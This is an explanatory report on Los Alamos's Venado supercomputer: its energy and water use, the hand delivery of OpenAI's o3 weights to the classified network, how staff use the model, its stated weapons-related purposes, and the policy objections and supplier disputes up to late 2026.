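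A threefold improvement is solid, but it is far smaller than the one NNSA described. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, who linked the project to the Genesis Mission, said the systems would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". A month has more than 43,000 minutes, so taken literally this means a speed-up of tens of thousands of times. The accelerators will add much more than the processors do, and AI agents might save researchers time in ways unrelated to chip speed. But NNSA gave no example of a problem that now takes months and would take minutes, and a discovery at Los Alamos often has to wait for a physical experiment, which a faster computer does not shorten.

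### Electricity and water

Venado drew 1.66 megawatts during its Linpack test. Running at that rate all year, it would use about 14.6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 1,400 American homes. Actual use could be higher or lower because the laboratory measured the power with the least strict of TOP500's three methods, the test apparently left out some of the superchips, and everyday programs usually work a machine less hard than Linpack.

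Venado uses little electricity for a computer of its speed. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which dates from 2016, ranked one place below Venado in June 2026 and needs 15.4 megawatts for a slightly lower score. Better chips have cut the electricity needed for the same work by about 90% in eight years.

But laboratories have mostly used such savings to build bigger machines. El Capitan is about 18 times as fast as Venado and draws about 18 times as much power, 29.7 megawatts. NNSA's announcement of Mission and Vision mentions lower energy use as a benefit of NVIDIA's processors but gives no power figure for either system. Efficient chips alone don't guarantee that the site will need less electricity, particularly as the federal government also plans to add another computing complex there.

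Water use depends on how the heat leaves the building. The liquid that cools the chips circulates in a closed loop and is not used up, but if the loop passes its heat to cooling towers, they remove it by evaporating water. Removing 1.66 megawatts entirely by evaporation would take about 60,000 litres a day, as much as some 50 American households use. A machine of El Capitan's size would need about a million litres a day, a more serious demand in a desert state. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, would use almost no water, but they need more electricity for their fans and work less well in hot weather.

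## OpenAI's reasoning models on the classified network

The laboratory and OpenAI announced on January 30, 2025, that Venado would run one of the company's reasoning models. The supercomputer was still open to outside researchers at the time.

### From agreement to launch

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) expected OpenAI's "latest o-series models", part of the line of reasoning models that began with o1. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) referred to "o1 or another o-series model", which left room for o3, released to the public in April. OpenAI also planned to work with Microsoft, its preferred supplier of computing, but didn't explain what Microsoft would do. The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention Microsoft, and neither partner gave a price.

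In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, which according to Vox held the weights of o3. Venado's move to the classified network was already under way. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing, attributed the speed of the move to "the incredible pace of innovation in AI" in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published that month.

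It is unclear when o3 was first used for classified work. If Keating's August date for the move is right, o3 may have run on an unclassified machine for up to three months. He writes that the system served a wide range of research before the move.

On August 28 the laboratory announced that o3 was running on the classified network. NNSA (2025) issued almost the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of "o3". Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called the deployment the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security "on a government computing resource like Venado". His claim is rather narrow. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) had given its employees a chatbot in May 2024, though only for sensitive but unclassified questions.

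Staff at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia now use o3 from their desktop computers, typing questions much as anyone does with ChatGPT. Officials did not let Keating try it.

### Why someone had to carry the weights

The classified network has no internet connection, so someone had to bring o3's weights to it in person.

OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would be one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, so the briefcases were probably used more for security than because of the file's size.

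To answer quickly, the computer has to keep the whole model in fast memory. If each of Venado's accelerators has 96 gigabytes, 11 of them could hold the model, with 56 gigabytes to spare. A real service would need more, because the computer also has to store intermediate results for every open conversation, and one copy of the model could not serve three laboratories. But even 20 copies would occupy only 220 of Venado's 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, or about 9%, leaving the rest free for simulations.

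A model on an isolated network can't search the web, so its answers can draw only on its training and what the laboratory gives it. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT overnight, but somebody has to deliver a new file to update the one on Venado. The company also can't monitor the conversations for misuse, as it can on its own servers, or switch the model off remotely.

The delivery also put a copy of the weights outside OpenAI's control. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that unreleased weights are valuable targets for countries with less computing power, and that closed networks "are not immune to cyberattacks". Its main concern is the less protected systems around those networks, where companies and laboratories exchange data. The United States could mistake an attempt to steal commercial secrets from these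 systems for nuclear espionage, and might retaliate more harshly than it would over ordinary theft.

The risk from theft of o3 is probably modest. Stealing from a guarded network with no outside connection is hard, and the model becomes less valuable to a thief each time a better one comes out. The risk would be greater if the laboratory received a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

### What the model does with secret data

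Press reports tend to run together three activities: asking the model about secret data, retraining the model on that data, and simulating weapons.

To ask about secret data, a researcher puts a question or a document into the conversation, and the model uses it to compute an answer. The weights stay the same. The laboratory's announcement supports this in general terms, describing staff using o3 on a classified system for national security research. Vox goes further and reports that the chatbot "now has access to" some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. The laboratory has not explained whether this means that staff paste in text or that the model can search whole archives. The model probably can't reach everything. Grider showed Keating a robotic tape library holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

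To retrain the model, engineers would show it many examples from the secret records and adjust its weights until it predicted them better. Facts from those records could then appear in answers to users with no need to know them, and the new weights would have to be secret too. Vox says the results of old nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence", which sounds like retraining, but neither the laboratory, NNSA nor OpenAI has announced that anyone retrained o3.

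In December 2025, three months after the launch, NNSA asked companies what they could offer for "fine-tuning, training, and deploying AI models in classified settings", which suggests that retraining was still at an early stage. In the request, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), NNSA also sought ways to combine general-purpose models with specialised ones built on its own data. It may already have been doing some of this on a small scale. The laboratory may also be using the old tests to train models that it builds itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) reports that the laboratory ran one of its own models on Venado in the open year to predict when materials fail.

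The weapons simulations are physics programs that Venado can run with or without o3. Grider was describing these simulations when he talked about blowing up a weapon in a thousand ways. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* incorrectly called Venado an "OpenAI-powered supercomputer", when in fact OpenAI's model runs on Venado.

Language models and simulations can work together, as they did in the URSA fusion test. Pairing o3 with simulations on Venado would be an obvious use of the model, but the laboratory has not announced any such work.

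### What it is for, and whether it helps

The stated purposes have moved closer to weapons over time. In January 2025 the laboratory listed treating disease, producing energy, protecting the power grid, detecting threats and studying basic physics as examples. OpenAI added nuclear security, which it described as "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide". By August the laboratory had named plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats as uses for Venado. Lang later talked to Keating about safer explosives, including ones made without toxic chemicals.

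Plutonium ageing illustrates what a language model can and can't do. Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the metal's structure and leaves helium inside it. The laboratory needs to know how long the plutonium cores of old weapons will keep working. A language model could help a physicist find a forgotten result in decades of reports or write the code to analyse a new experiment, but it can't measure how long the cores will last.

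NNSA describes its goals for AI more bluntly than OpenAI does. When it announced its request to companies, NNSA (2025) listed "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as part of its mission under Genesis. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a page on national security, suggests that AI in manufacturing and certification might "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". Few readers of OpenAI's announcement would have guessed that faster weapons development was among the aims, though one can argue that a dependable arsenal deters attack and so reduces the risk of war.

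The evidence that o3 helps is mostly testimony. Grider told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and said, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." He runs the computers and is well placed to see how much people use them. Heavy use shows that staff find the tool convenient, but it doesn't show that their work is better or that the answers are right. The participants' shifting opinions in the large biology trial suggest that impressions of these tools are a poor substitute for measurements.

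Other claims of benefit are weaker than they look. The phrase "hundreds of applications", describing uses of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, appears in the August announcement, but it was also in the January one, months before o3 arrived. The scientific breakthroughs credited to Venado in the August announcement date from the machine's first year, and the laboratory does not attribute them to OpenAI's models. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, predicted at the launch that work that once took years "could happen in months".

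Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI appears to have published a measured result from o3 on Venado, such as an error rate or a comparison with staff who worked without the model. Secrecy explains only part of this, because the laboratory could time people on harmless tasks, as it did with the biology volunteers, and publish the results without revealing anything about weapons.

### Objections and replies

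Some of the unease is about having a company that sells a consumer chatbot help to maintain nuclear weapons, and perhaps improve them. OpenAI responded in January 2025 by calling the work "highly consequential" and arguing that its commitment to national security required it to help. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

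The review is a real safeguard if the reviewers can refuse a use, but OpenAI has not published what they would reject or whether they have rejected anything. The reviewers also depend on the laboratory to tell them what its staff are doing, unless they can read the conversations on site.

OpenAI has since set firmer limits in its 2026 contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, so the contract does not cover it. Even if the same limits applied there, they would not stop a chemist from using o3 to design an explosive.

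OpenAI trains its public models to decline some questions about weapons, which would get in the way of work at a weapons laboratory. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked the company for "minimal refusal rates". Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said whether the copy of o3 on Venado refuses fewer requests than the public version.

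A more practical problem is that a language model can give a false answer as fluently as a true one, and even its designers can't always explain how it arrived at either. Keating discussed this in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), along with "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine by default. He was talking mainly about nuclear command, where a president might have 30 minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate, whereas a physicist at Los Alamos usually has time to check the answer.

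How much that helps depends on the task. URSA's first fusion design yielded nothing, and the simulation showed it at once. Errors in code that o3 writes will often be easy to see too. But if o3 summarises 40 years of test records and leaves out the one that matters, nobody will notice without reading the records, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Without test explosions, a wrong conclusion about how a whole weapon behaves could go uncorrected for a long time.

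Relying on one supplier has risks, as the government's quarrel with Anthropic showed. In July 2025 Livermore extended Anthropic's Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy had begun reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) warned that agencies might have to unwind major projects.

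A similar order against OpenAI would presumably end the use of o3 at Los Alamos. If OpenAI itself withdrew over a dispute, the laboratory would lose future models and technical help, but o3 would keep running because the weights are already on the laboratory's machine.

The government has also been adding suppliers. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). NNSA is paying Amazon's cloud business $10 million for a pilot in a classified cloud (FedScoop, *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*). The Pentagon agreements and the NNSA pilot don't put a second company's model on Venado, but they would make it easier to switch suppliers.

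The lack of outside scrutiny is harder to answer. Cleared colleagues can review one another's work, and NNSA oversees the laboratory. NNSA has the right expertise, since it leads the government's testing of AI models for nuclear risks, but it is not fully independent because it wants the technology to succeed. OpenAI's cleared researchers are not independent either, since they work for the supplier. Outsiders can sometimes obtain information by suing, as The Intercept did to get the records behind Biddle's story, but lawsuits are slow and unlikely to reveal the details of weapons research.

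The Department of Energy's general rules on generative AI may not cover all the work on Venado. The department's policy, *DOE P 203.1* (December 2025), requires generative AI systems to follow existing departmental orders but is not meant to restrict "foundational GenAI research" or experimental development. How much of the work on Venado falls under that exception is not public.

### Where things stand in late 2026

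As of early December 2026, neither partner has announced a replacement for o3 on Venado. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), the latest public statement, dates from July and refers only to "advanced reasoning models" on the machine. The plural is weak evidence of a newer model, since the laboratory also wrote of "models" when it launched o3. A newer model may have been installed without an announcement. If not, staff are using one that is more than a year and a half old, and they can easily compare it with the models available to them at home.

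OpenAI's wider agreement with the Department of Energy has not visibly changed this. The two signed a memorandum of understanding on December 18, 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes it as a framework for sharing information that leaves actual projects to later agreements. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and xAI among the other organizations that had signed agreements.

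OpenAI made more concrete promises on July 22, 2026. It committed $4 million of access to Codex, its coding agent, for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, or $2,000 each. It committed another $3 million of model use to two research campaigns, one to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures and one to survey which scientific problems AI can already advance without new experiments. Researchers can also buy up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million. After subtracting that payment, these offers are worth at most $14.5 million, which is small compared with the more than $800 million in partner commitments that the Department of Energy (2026) announced the same day. OpenAI put no price on its other offers, which include early access to some models for laboratory leaders.

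Codex and OpenAI's other paid services normally run on the company's own computers, and OpenAI did not say any of the new access would extend to classified networks. The July package therefore seems to help researchers in open science more than the weapons staff who use Venado.

No public announcement names another company's language model on Venado or elsewhere at Los Alamos. Staff may well use others, since laboratories do not announce every subscription, and Amazon's pilot could be serving Los Alamos without NNSA having said so. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) began seeking partners to build open-weight models for science, whose weights anyone may download. Los Alamos could copy one onto a drive and install it on Venado without waiting for a company to deliver it.
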